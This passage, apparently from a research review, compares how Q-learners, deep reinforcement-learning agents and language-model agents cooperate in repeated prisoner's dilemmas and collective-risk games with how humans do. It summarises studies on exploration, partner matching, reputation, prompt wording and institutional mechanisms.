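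An outdated Q-table entry can easily hide an advantage of 2 points. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that the process begins with both agents always defecting. Each eventually rates cooperation after mutual defection slightly higher than defection. If they switch at about the same time, both receive R, which reinforces the switch. Each agent now rarely exploits its partner, so it rarely updates the entry for what follows exploitation. That entry still reflects the period when mutual defection continued indefinitely, which was worth 25/(1 − 0.95) = 500, but its true value in the new cycle is about 724. An error of just over 2 points would be enough to make cooperation look better.

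More exploration should correct the entry, and in the simulations it did make the rule less common. But the rule persisted even when the exploration rate never fell below 5%. Exploration also declined more slowly in that run than in the baseline, so the run does not isolate the effect of the 5% minimum.

Kasberger and colleagues found that the strategies people play describe the Q-learners' moves poorly. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, those strategies alone accounted for only 65% of moves, compared with 99% for the full list of strategies and 50% for tossing a coin.

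### New partners between encounters

In the main comparison, people changed partners after each encounter, while the Q-learners played one unbroken encounter with the same partner. Kasberger and colleagues therefore ran two further versions in which an encounter ended with probability 1 − δ after each round and the learners could tell the first round of an encounter from later ones.

When the same two learners met in every encounter, cooperation rates and strategies were similar to those in the main experiment. Having ten learners change partners between encounters, as people did, made the comparison fairer and widened the gap between learners and people. The learners' cooperation stayed below 10% in every game except the two with δ = 0.95 and R of 40 or 48. At R = 48 and δ = 0.9, for example, people cooperated 89% of the time.

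When the algorithms changed partners, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger, which fixed pairs almost never learned, became the main cooperative strategy. Win-shift-lose-shift probably depends on two agents switching together and then continuing to meet, which is unlikely in a group of ten. People in the same situation also used grim trigger, but alongside tit-for-tat, which the algorithms rarely learned.

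Whether algorithms play win-shift-lose-shift or grim trigger depends on how they are matched with partners. Kasberger and colleagues point out that groups of ten trained for longer, because all ten agents had to settle, so the length of training may explain some of the difference.

### What people bring to their first encounter

Human experiments start with players who are already willing to cooperate under some conditions. In the four new games, people cooperated in 68% to 73% of rounds in their first encounter and 86% to 99% in their last. A session of 15 encounters lasts about 150 rounds on average at δ = 0.9 and 300 at δ = 0.95. After 300 rounds, a baseline Q-learner still chooses at random 86% of the time.

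An untrained Q-learner also cooperates in about half of all rounds, but it treats cooperators no better than defectors. Two such learners therefore first learn to defect, as described earlier, however much weight they give to future rewards.

People's advantage may come partly from knowing the rules rather than from goodwill. Participants learned the payoffs and the chance of another round from the instructions, and took a quiz before play began. They could work out before their first move that retaliation was possible, while a Q-learner has to discover even the payoffs by trial and error. But knowing the rules can't explain all of people's cooperation, because they still cooperated 8% of the time at R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where no cooperative equilibrium exists.

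Changing the algorithms' starting values did not give them the same advantage. Setting every Q-table entry initially to the highest value the game could yield raised cooperation from 60% to 75% at R = 48 and δ = 0.95, but left it at about 0.4% at R = 40 and δ = 0.75. These values are the same for both actions in every state, so they give a learner no initial preference for reciprocating. A closer test of what people bring to the game would start the Q-learners with a strategy like tit-for-tat and see whether they kept it.

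### Learning only the opening move

People may have much less to learn than reinforcement learners because they already have a way of responding to partners. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested this with a model in which experience changes only how likely a player is to cooperate in the first round of an encounter. In later rounds, all players follow the same fixed rule. They keep cooperating if both cooperated in the last round, keep defecting if both defected, and each cooperate with a probability of about 1/3 if only one defected.

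The initial chance of opening with cooperation depends on how far δ lies above or below the threshold for risk dominance. Payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round and mutual defection 0. After each encounter, the model adds up a player's payoffs and makes the player's opening action more likely in proportion to the total. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation therefore strongly reinforce a cooperative opening, while an encounter of mutual defection leaves the chance unchanged.

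Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted this model's six parameters to some of the 161 sessions and used it to predict cooperation in the others. The full data set covers 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. The model predicted average cooperation at least as well as machine-learning methods with no theory of behaviour built in. Letting experience change responses after every one-round history did not noticeably improve predictions of a session's average, though individuals may still revise their later responses.

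The payoffs show how much easier this makes learning to cooperate. The gap between people and baseline Q-learners is largest in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75. If both players in that game follow the fixed rule after the opening round, with the probability after a mismatch set to exactly 1/3, a player's total discounted payoff is as follows.

| Player's opening move | Partner opens with cooperation | Partner opens with defection |
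|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 160 | 97.5 |
| **Defect** | 135.5 | 100 |

Opening with cooperation gains 24.5 points if the partner does the same and loses 2.5 if the partner does not, so it is the better choice if more than 9% of partners open with cooperation. People can discover this within a few encounters because their partners already respond in ways that reward a cooperative opening.

Q-learners also have to learn those responses. In the main experiment by Kasberger and colleagues, the opening move could hardly matter because each pair had only one opening round in all its training. Cooperation rates stayed much the same when fixed pairs played repeated opening rounds, so the opening move was not what held the algorithms back. A model that tracks only that move can predict people well, but it would miss most of what changes in a Q-learner.

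Groups of human players can diverge too. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used their model to simulate sessions far longer than any experiment. In games where δ was close to the threshold for risk dominance, cooperation rates still ranged from 0 to 79% across the middle 90% of sessions after 10,000 encounters. Players with the same learning rule met different partners early on, and some settled into defecting even in games that strongly favour cooperation. These results come from simulated people, but the model also reproduces a pattern in the real data, where sessions differ most when δ is near the threshold.

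### When payoffs are noisy

Human experiments also suggest that noisy payoffs make cooperation harder to learn. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (2006), Bereby-Meyer and Roth had 198 people play 20 ten-round games, each with a new partner. Mutual cooperation paid each player 10.5 cents in one condition and gave each a 10.5% chance of winning a dollar in another. The other payoffs worked the same way, so expected earnings were identical. Everyone could see exactly what their partner had done.

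With fixed payoffs, the share of people who cooperated in the first round rose from 61% in the first encounter to 93% in the last. With lotteries, it went from 40% to 48%, which was not a statistically significant change. Some groups with fixed payoffs started at 50% and still learned to cooperate, so the lottery groups' lower starting point does not explain the difference.

A third condition had fixed payoffs but displayed the results of lotteries that did not affect earnings. First-round cooperation there rose from 61% to 92%, so the cause was the reward itself rather than the extra information. After mutual cooperation in the lottery condition, 83% of people cooperated again if they had won and 68% if they had lost.

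Noise had the opposite effect on 172 other participants, who changed partners after every round and learned to defect. Their cooperation fell to about 10% after 20 rounds with fixed payoffs, but took 180 rounds to fall that far when payoffs were lotteries. Bereby-Meyer and Roth conclude that noise slows learning, whether people are learning to cooperate or to defect. In repeated games, noise reduces cooperation further because players have less reason to cooperate when their partners are slow to reciprocate.

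Q-learners may respond to noisy payoffs differently from people. Their learning rate is usually constant, so their estimates keep fluctuating even after long training. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a 10.5% chance of a dollar, the estimate of the immediate payoff from mutual cooperation would have a standard deviation of about 9 cents. On average, exploiting a cooperator pays only 7 cents more than mutual cooperation, and mutual cooperation pays only 3 cents more than mutual defection. Noise this large could therefore repeatedly reverse a learner's preferences as well as slow its learning.

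It is unclear whether this would help or hurt cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn found that fluctuations in learning helped Q-learners escape mutual defection, but those fluctuations came from chance runs of moves, which affected both partners at once. Separate lotteries would often push one partner towards cooperation and leave the other defecting. Kasberger and colleagues used fixed payoffs and list outside noise as a question for later work, so we can't assume that the human result either holds or reverses for reinforcement learners.

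### Seeing who does what

People often contribute more when others can identify them, and one experiment found the same in deep reinforcement learners. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment, partly reusing results from an earlier paper. In the video game it used, Clean Up, five players earn points by collecting apples in an orchard. Apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough, and pollution keeps building up. A player who leaves the orchard to clean the river helps everyone but collects no apples in the meantime.

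In the identifiable condition, each player had its own colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own contribution. The 120 human participants were split into 24 groups, and each group played seven episodes in each condition. The team also trained 120 neural networks as agents for each condition, using an actor-critic method.

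| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps a group spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Points a group earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |

The human and agent versions differed in episode length and in how fast apples and pollution grew, so only comparisons within each version are meaningful. Making players identifiable increased cleaning by about 18% for people and 41% for agents.

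However, the agents' reward did not consist of apples alone. Hughes and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on the gap between an agent's recent cleaning and the group's average:

penalty = a × (amount below the average) + b × (amount above the average)

Only one of the two amounts is above zero at any time. The weight a was about 2.7 and b about 0.18, so falling behind the group reduced an agent's reward 15 times as much as getting ahead of it by the same amount. The agents had an incentive to avoid looking less generous than others because the designers had put that penalty into their reward.

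Agents in both conditions had this penalty, but under anonymity they received very noisy information about who had cleaned. The experiment therefore shows that agents with a reputation penalty cooperate more when they can see contributions clearly, but not that visibility would help agents rewarded only for apples. Most standard learning agents do not cooperate in Clean Up at all, and the Q-learners described earlier often failed to cooperate even when everyone could see reputations.

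People seem to come to the game already concerned about what others think of them. In questionnaires after the game, participants rated how much they had worried about others' opinions of their cleaning, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. Hughes and colleagues claim only that a model that includes this concern reproduces the difference between conditions, not that the concern must be what drives people's cooperation. They expect that anonymity would not affect other designs that make agents cooperate, such as a dislike of unequal rewards, because these do not depend on who did what, but they did not run that comparison.

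A second similarity is that both people and agents took turns more in the identifiable condition. This is more informative than the first, because nothing in the reward specifically encouraged turn-taking. Groups could also share the work by dividing the river into territories, but those that took turns more earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the others soon see fewer apples, so they can learn to connect the two events. Five agents moving at random would almost never stay in five separate territories long enough to learn that this works.

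### Is the gap only about Q-tables?

Most of the evidence that algorithms cooperate less than people comes from tabular Q-learning, a simple method that few developers would choose for a complex task. Its results also depend on its settings. In the games with δ of at least 0.9 and R of 40 or 48, about 70% of learners always defected at a learning rate of 0.05, but only about 20% did at 0.1 or more. As described above, more exploration was enough to make the algorithms cooperate more than people in some games.

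Kasberger and colleagues tested the algorithms with 75 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory. In every combination, people cooperated more than the algorithms on average over the twelve games, by 20 to 50 percentage points. People also cooperated more in over three quarters of the individual games. The main pattern held under five other ways of setting the starting values, so the gap does not depend on a single choice of settings.

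But these are 75 versions of the same method. The team cites a 2021 study by Matthias Hettich in which neural networks behaved much like Q-tables, but that study used a pricing game, so it is weak evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. The team leaves open whether other learning rules or ways of representing the game would close the gap. Having learners also update the entry for the action they did not take would probably widen it, since studies the team cites found less cooperation among such learners.

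Other learned policies can cooperate reliably. The sequence models of Weis and colleagues did so after training against a mixed pool of opponents, and the selfish learners of McAvoy and colleagues did so when they kept changing partners in a large population. In both studies, the learners' partners already rewarded cooperation to some degree, as people's partners do in laboratory experiments. Neither study compared its agents with people, so neither shows whether such agents would match people across a range of games.

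The objection therefore succeeds against the broad claim that reinforcement learners cooperate less than people, but it does not support the original inference that the same incentives are enough to produce the same behaviour. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time, while Q-learners almost never did.

In 2023, Kasberger and colleagues found that cooperation by GPT-3.5, an early language model, did not change with the discount factor or the reward. This suggests that GPT-3.5 was a poor stand-in for people, even though training on human writing could have given it habits that Q-learners lack.

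## Language-model agents in repeated dilemmas

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing and then tune it to follow instructions, and its initial behaviour towards a partner can come from either stage. The model's weights usually stay fixed during play, so it can adapt to a partner only through its prompt, which contains the rules and some record of earlier rounds. If that record is removed, the agent loses everything it has learned about its partner.

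In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), the usual reference point for this work, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models of its generation play a range of two-player games. The models did well in games where pursuing self-interest pays, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games that required coordination. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, much like a grim trigger player. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and later models often behave differently.

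### Telling adaptation from habit

An agent that always cooperates with a copy of itself could be playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation. Researchers can test whether it adapts by changing the incentives, pairing it with partners for which they can calculate the best reply, and looking for moves that can't benefit it whatever its partners do.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, did all three in 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. Everyone sees all past contributions. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

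If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the remaining 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does best by reaching the target if p is above 1/2. If p is below 1/2, it does best by contributing nothing, and when p is 0, players who contribute only lose money.

The table shows the average contribution per player when six copies of one model played together. The standard prompt stated that the group "must" reach the target but gave agents no individual goal. The last three columns come from a neutrally worded version that instructed agents to care only about their own final cash.

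| Model | Standard prompt, p = 0 | Standard prompt, p = 0.1 and 0.9 | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

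Under the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at any other level. Neutral wording alone had little effect on this, but stating the goal nearly eliminated zero-risk contributions by Claude and Gemini and cut Qwen's sharply. These agents responded more to an instruction than to the size of the risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people did respond to the risk, and their groups succeeded half of the time when the risk p was 0.9 but never when it was 0.1.

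Equal contributions at low and high risk are weaker evidence of a habit than contributions at zero risk, because an agent strongly averse to losing everything could sensibly contribute 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of it. That aversion would explain how Claude and Gemini behaved when given a stated goal, and how GPT-5.6 Luna behaved under the standard prompt. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when given the goal, contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

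Huynh and colleagues also asked agents, in separate calls, whether contributing a full share would earn more on average than contributing nothing. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Asking a model about a game is therefore a poor way to predict how it will play.

### How agents respond to their partners

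In 1,000 of the 3,950 games, Huynh and colleagues paired one model with five scripted partners. The model's best response is to contribute nothing if the partners always contribute 0, because the target is then out of reach, or if they always contribute 4, because they reach it without help. But an agent that doesn't know its partners' rule may reasonably contribute at first.

Contributions made after the outcome is settled are more revealing. At that stage, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 1 unit or less per game. Qwen contributed 12.1 units when its partners gave nothing, although at most four rounds and 16 units remained. Grok contributed 16.2 units when its partners gave the maximum. Arithmetic mistakes may explain part of these late contributions, because the prompt did not show the running total.

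Despite the paper's title, most of the models adapted to their partners in some way. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with fixed-amount partners, while risk explained at most 5%. But agents played the exact best response in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share, which most agents tended to contribute anyway. The sequence models that Weis and colleagues trained to infer their co-player were much better at finding a best response.

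Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, ran a similar test in the prisoner's dilemma, using five small models with publicly available weights. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were standard instruction-tuned models. Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Olmo 3 7B were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each model played 30-round games against generous and extortionate opponents.

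Qwen3 cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and DeepSeek 33 points more. Olmo cooperated about equally with both, as did the instruction-tuned models on average. Llama cooperated 28 points more after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation, which makes it easy to exploit again.

Qwen3's written reasoning mistakenly ignored how its partner would respond later. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a partner that cooperates with probability p earns 3p on average in a single round, while defecting earns 4p + 1. Qwen3 calculated this correctly and defected. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total widened its gap between generous and extortionate partners from 53 to 80 points. Since the reminder didn't change the game, Qwen3 must already have been able to respond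 more selectively. Llama showed no clear improvement with the same reminder.

### Which mechanisms sustain cooperation

Changing the game's institutions can have a larger effect than changing the prompt. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several mechanisms that can support cooperation among selfish players. They used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players can gain by slightly undercutting the other's price. They told every agent to maximise its own points.

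The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually defected.

In the repetition condition, agents kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds, and played another round with probability 0.8. In the reputation conditions, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record, either alone or with the recent records of that partner's earlier partners.

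The other two mechanisms rely on binding commitments. A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a rule announced in advance. The rule might be to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract makes payments between players depend on their actions. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a defector must pay 1.5 points to a partner that cooperates, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which proposal to use.

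The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that universal defection yields 0 and full cooperation yields 1.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
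| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The margins of error are too wide to tell whether repetition or mediation worked better, and each combination of models had only three runs. Reputation's weak effect is surprising, because all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. It may have been weak partly because agents didn't reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record.

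In the reputation conditions, agents cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although the incentives favour the opposite. Under repetition, the chance of another round made no clear difference. This is weak evidence that agents ignored it, because cooperation was a reasonable choice at all three chances Tewolde and colleagues tested (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9). With these payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium above 0.5 and risk-dominant above 2/3.

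The "after selection" column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common. No agent changes how it plays, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.99 comes from replacing some models with others. Someone who deploys a fixed mix of models should expect results closer to the first column.

Selection can also work against cooperation. In the collective-risk game, agents who contribute less than others in their group earn more than those others. Huynh and colleagues calculated which of their five models would spread if agents imitated higher earners. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At p = 0.9, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if every model was equally common. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Gemini's groups reached the target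 with no waste, which helped Gemini because agents were also compared with those in other groups.

### Anonymous societies of five

CoopEval's reputation agents had some information about each new partner, but Jung and colleagues withheld this in societies of five agents, all using the same model. In each episode, every pair played one ten-round encounter. Agents saw the history of the current encounter and the total numbers of cooperative and defecting moves in earlier episodes, but could not recognise a partner they had met before.

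In some societies, two of the five agents had instructions to keep cooperating and not to retaliate. Among the reasoning models, the other three agents cooperated more than agents did in societies without these persistent cooperators, but among the instruction-tuned models they cooperated less on average.

Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and the reasoning models as short-sighted. These labels fit the 30-round encounters better than they fit the rest of the evidence. In one-round games with no information about the partner's reputation, the instruction-tuned models cooperated only 20% of the time and the reasoning models 60%. A model that tolerates exploitation in a long encounter may still rarely cooperate with an unknown partner.

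Reasoning models cooperated more with partners that had high public scores, by 53 percentage points, and instruction-tuned models did so by 37. When agents read a sentence in the prompt saying that future opponents would see their choice, cooperation rose by 12 and 4 points respectively, even though the episode ended after that choice. Unlike the agents that Hughes and colleagues trained, these models had no game reward that penalised a poor reputation.

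### Matching the average but not the individuals

A population of language models can reproduce how much people cooperate without reproducing how individuals behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed nine open-weight models in the networks from a large human experiment. One was a lattice of 625 players with about four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the connections changed at random every round.

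Neighbours earned 7 points each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator got nothing. The prompts called the two actions green and brown to make the game harder to recognise.

The models differed so much that the team chose one, Llama 4, for the detailed comparison. Its average cooperation on the lattice was closest to the human average, but that match is partly a result of the team selecting the model for it. Llama 4 also reproduced the early fall in cooperation, its later levelling off, and the similar cooperation levels in the two fixed networks.

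The table compares its average cooperation with people's. The last two columns show the split within a population, measured as before by the variance between players as a share of its maximum. These values are calculated here from the reported averages and standard deviations.

| Network | Cooperation, people | Cooperation, Llama 4 | Split, people | Split, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 37% | 29% | 12% | 2% |
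| Varied numbers of neighbours, fixed | 41% | 31% | 10% | 10% |
| Lattice, changing connections | 29% | 24% | 21% | 1% |
| Varied numbers, changing connections | 32% | 36% | 20% | 3% |

In three of the four conditions, copies of Llama 4 behaved much more alike than people did. The exception was the fixed network in which agents had different numbers of neighbours, where their different positions probably made them behave differently. Even there, Llama 4 matched the distribution of individual people's behaviour slightly less well than simulated players who each cooperated at random at the average human rate.

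The agents also responded to their neighbours differently than people did. In the human experiment, people's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. Llama 4's response was often steeper, and on the fixed lattice it went in the opposite direction after the agent itself had defected. Replacing 20% of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data but did not correct this mismatch.

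A simulation with copies of one model can miss a minority of persistent cooperators or defectors, even if its average behaviour looks realistic. Giving agents different personas or varying the randomness of their answers did not fix this in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' tests.

### Two types of model

Differences between models can also look like polarisation. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) reported in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* that models divide into "Adaptive Egoists", which put their own interests first but respond to social norms, and "Altruistic Optimizers", which consistently put the group first.

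The game modelled migration between neighbourhoods. In each run, 225 agents running the same language model lived in nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's satisfaction was highest in a half-full block, and it fell faster as the block emptied than as it filled. An agent that moved from a block of 20 residents to one of 29 raised its own satisfaction from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowered the total satisfaction of the 48 other residents of the two blocks by 1.34. The prompt told agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's.

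In the table, altruistic moves raised total satisfaction without benefiting the agent that moved, and egoistic moves lowered total satisfaction without harming that agent. In some runs, agents could also post on a shared message board.

| Model | Final satisfaction, share of maximum | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves | Altruistic moves with message board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
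| o3-mini | 86% | 0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 51.9% | 22.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 0% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models egoists. The outcomes fall into two groups, but the models' behaviour does not divide as clearly. Qwen2.5-7B made no egoistic moves without the message board. DeepSeek-R1 made more egoistic moves than o1-mini, and the message board reduced altruistic moves by DeepSeek-V3.1. Some percentages may also rest on very few moves. Gemini's, for example, are consistent with 7 altruistic moves out of 13.

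These results show differences between models, but not agents diverging as they interact, because every agent in a run used the same model. We also can't infer from an altruistic move in this game whether the agent would reciprocate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A population that mixed the two types might be split from the first round, before the agents had learned anything about each other.

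### What persistent defectors change

Researchers can detect drift during interaction by adding agents that never change and measuring how the others respond. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* with 104 agents in a network, each with about six neighbours. They instructed five agents to defect in every round of a five-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A comparison population played without these defectors.

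Cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% among agents using GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% among agents using GLM-4.7. However, these rates include the five defectors' own moves, and retaliation against them lowers the rates further. In the five pairs that Chen and colleagues summarise, the ordinary agent cooperated with the defector once and then defected four times. The table gives estimates of how much of the fall these two effects explain, assuming that every defector has six ordinary neighbours who all respond this way.

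| | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without persistent defectors | 95.4% | 77.9% |
| After counting the defectors' own moves | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| After also counting retaliation against them | 87.2% | 71.4% |
| Measured cooperation | 83.0% | 65.4% |

About 4 points of GPT-5.5's fall and 6 points of GLM-4.7's remain. Ordinary agents may have become less willing to cooperate with each other after meeting a defector, which would be genuine drift. But chance could also explain some of the difference, since the results average only three random seeds. The amount of retaliation is also uncertain, because a fuller trace of one of the five pairs shows the ordinary agent cooperating three times, which conflicts with the summary.

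Chen and colleagues also found much larger changes in opinions after adding agents with extreme views. In a simulated financial crisis, average answers on a seven-point scale shifted by 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. This comparison is weaker than the one in the dilemma because the baseline was a survey taken before any interaction. If the crisis scenario or the discussion made agents more alarmed, their answers would have shifted even without extremists. That would also explain why the shift was almost the same with one extremist as with ten.

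A strong immediate response may also fade. In a simulated election, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had moved 2.5 points towards the extremists' views after one round, but only 0.9 points by the fifth. Agents using the other three models stayed close to their first-round positions. Measuring only after one round would have made all four models look similar.

### When wording changes the outcome

Small changes to a prompt can affect cooperation more than persistent defectors do. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same strategic persona, written in different formats. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23.0% with a more descriptive one.

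The team also changed how the prompt described the game, for example by adding moral language. They presented earlier rounds in either tabular or narrative form, with or without summary statistics. The table shows the largest difference in average cooperation between any two versions, with 30 runs of each.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
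| Persona format | 75.2 points | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Memory format | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Persona format had a statistically significant effect on all four models, while memory format had a significant effect only on GPT-5.2. The persona effect may not be due to format alone if the versions mean different things to a reader. For example, an added detail that suggests caution or competitiveness would change the instructions.

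Ye and colleagues then compared the persona's effect when identical agents played each other with its average effect against four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, random play, always cooperate and always defect. For GPT-5.2, switching between the plain and descriptive versions changed cooperation by 27 points against fixed opponents and 75 points between copies. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude and Gemini, by 46 and 29 points, but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek.

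Reciprocity can produce this kind of amplification. Suppose a new persona directly lowers an agent's cooperation by 27 points, and each agent also cooperates 0.64 points less for every point its partner's cooperation falls. When both agents have the new persona, each responds to the other's decline, and each agent's cooperation falls by a total of 27/(1 − 0.64) = 75 points.

The choice of fixed opponents may also explain part of the difference. Whatever its persona, an agent has good reason to defect against an opponent that plays randomly or always defects, so the persona affects its choices less. Testing a model against a few simple strategies may therefore greatly understate how much personas will affect a population of its copies.

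### How far to trust a cooperation rate

A cooperation rate is specific to the model, prompt, partners and payoffs tested. GPT-5.2 almost always defected in CoopEval's one-round games, but in Ye and colleagues' repeated game it cooperated 98% of the time with one persona and 23% with another. Repeating the same test would make each rate more precise, but wouldn't make it apply to other configurations.

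Some results are less fragile. When Huynh and colleagues reworded their standard prompt in two ways, or removed the randomness from the models' answers, the average contribution of four of their five models changed by no more than about one unit. Grok's fell from 35.1 to 20.6 under one rewording. Results that hold under such changes are more trustworthy, particularly if they also hold with different partners.

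Agents can contribute a stable average amount and still fail to cooperate effectively. At positive risk, Qwen3-235B agents contributed about 18.4 units each, compared with an equal share of 20. But almost all of them contributed nothing in the last round, so groups of six Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games. A single Qwen agent could also cause a group of other agents to fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games.
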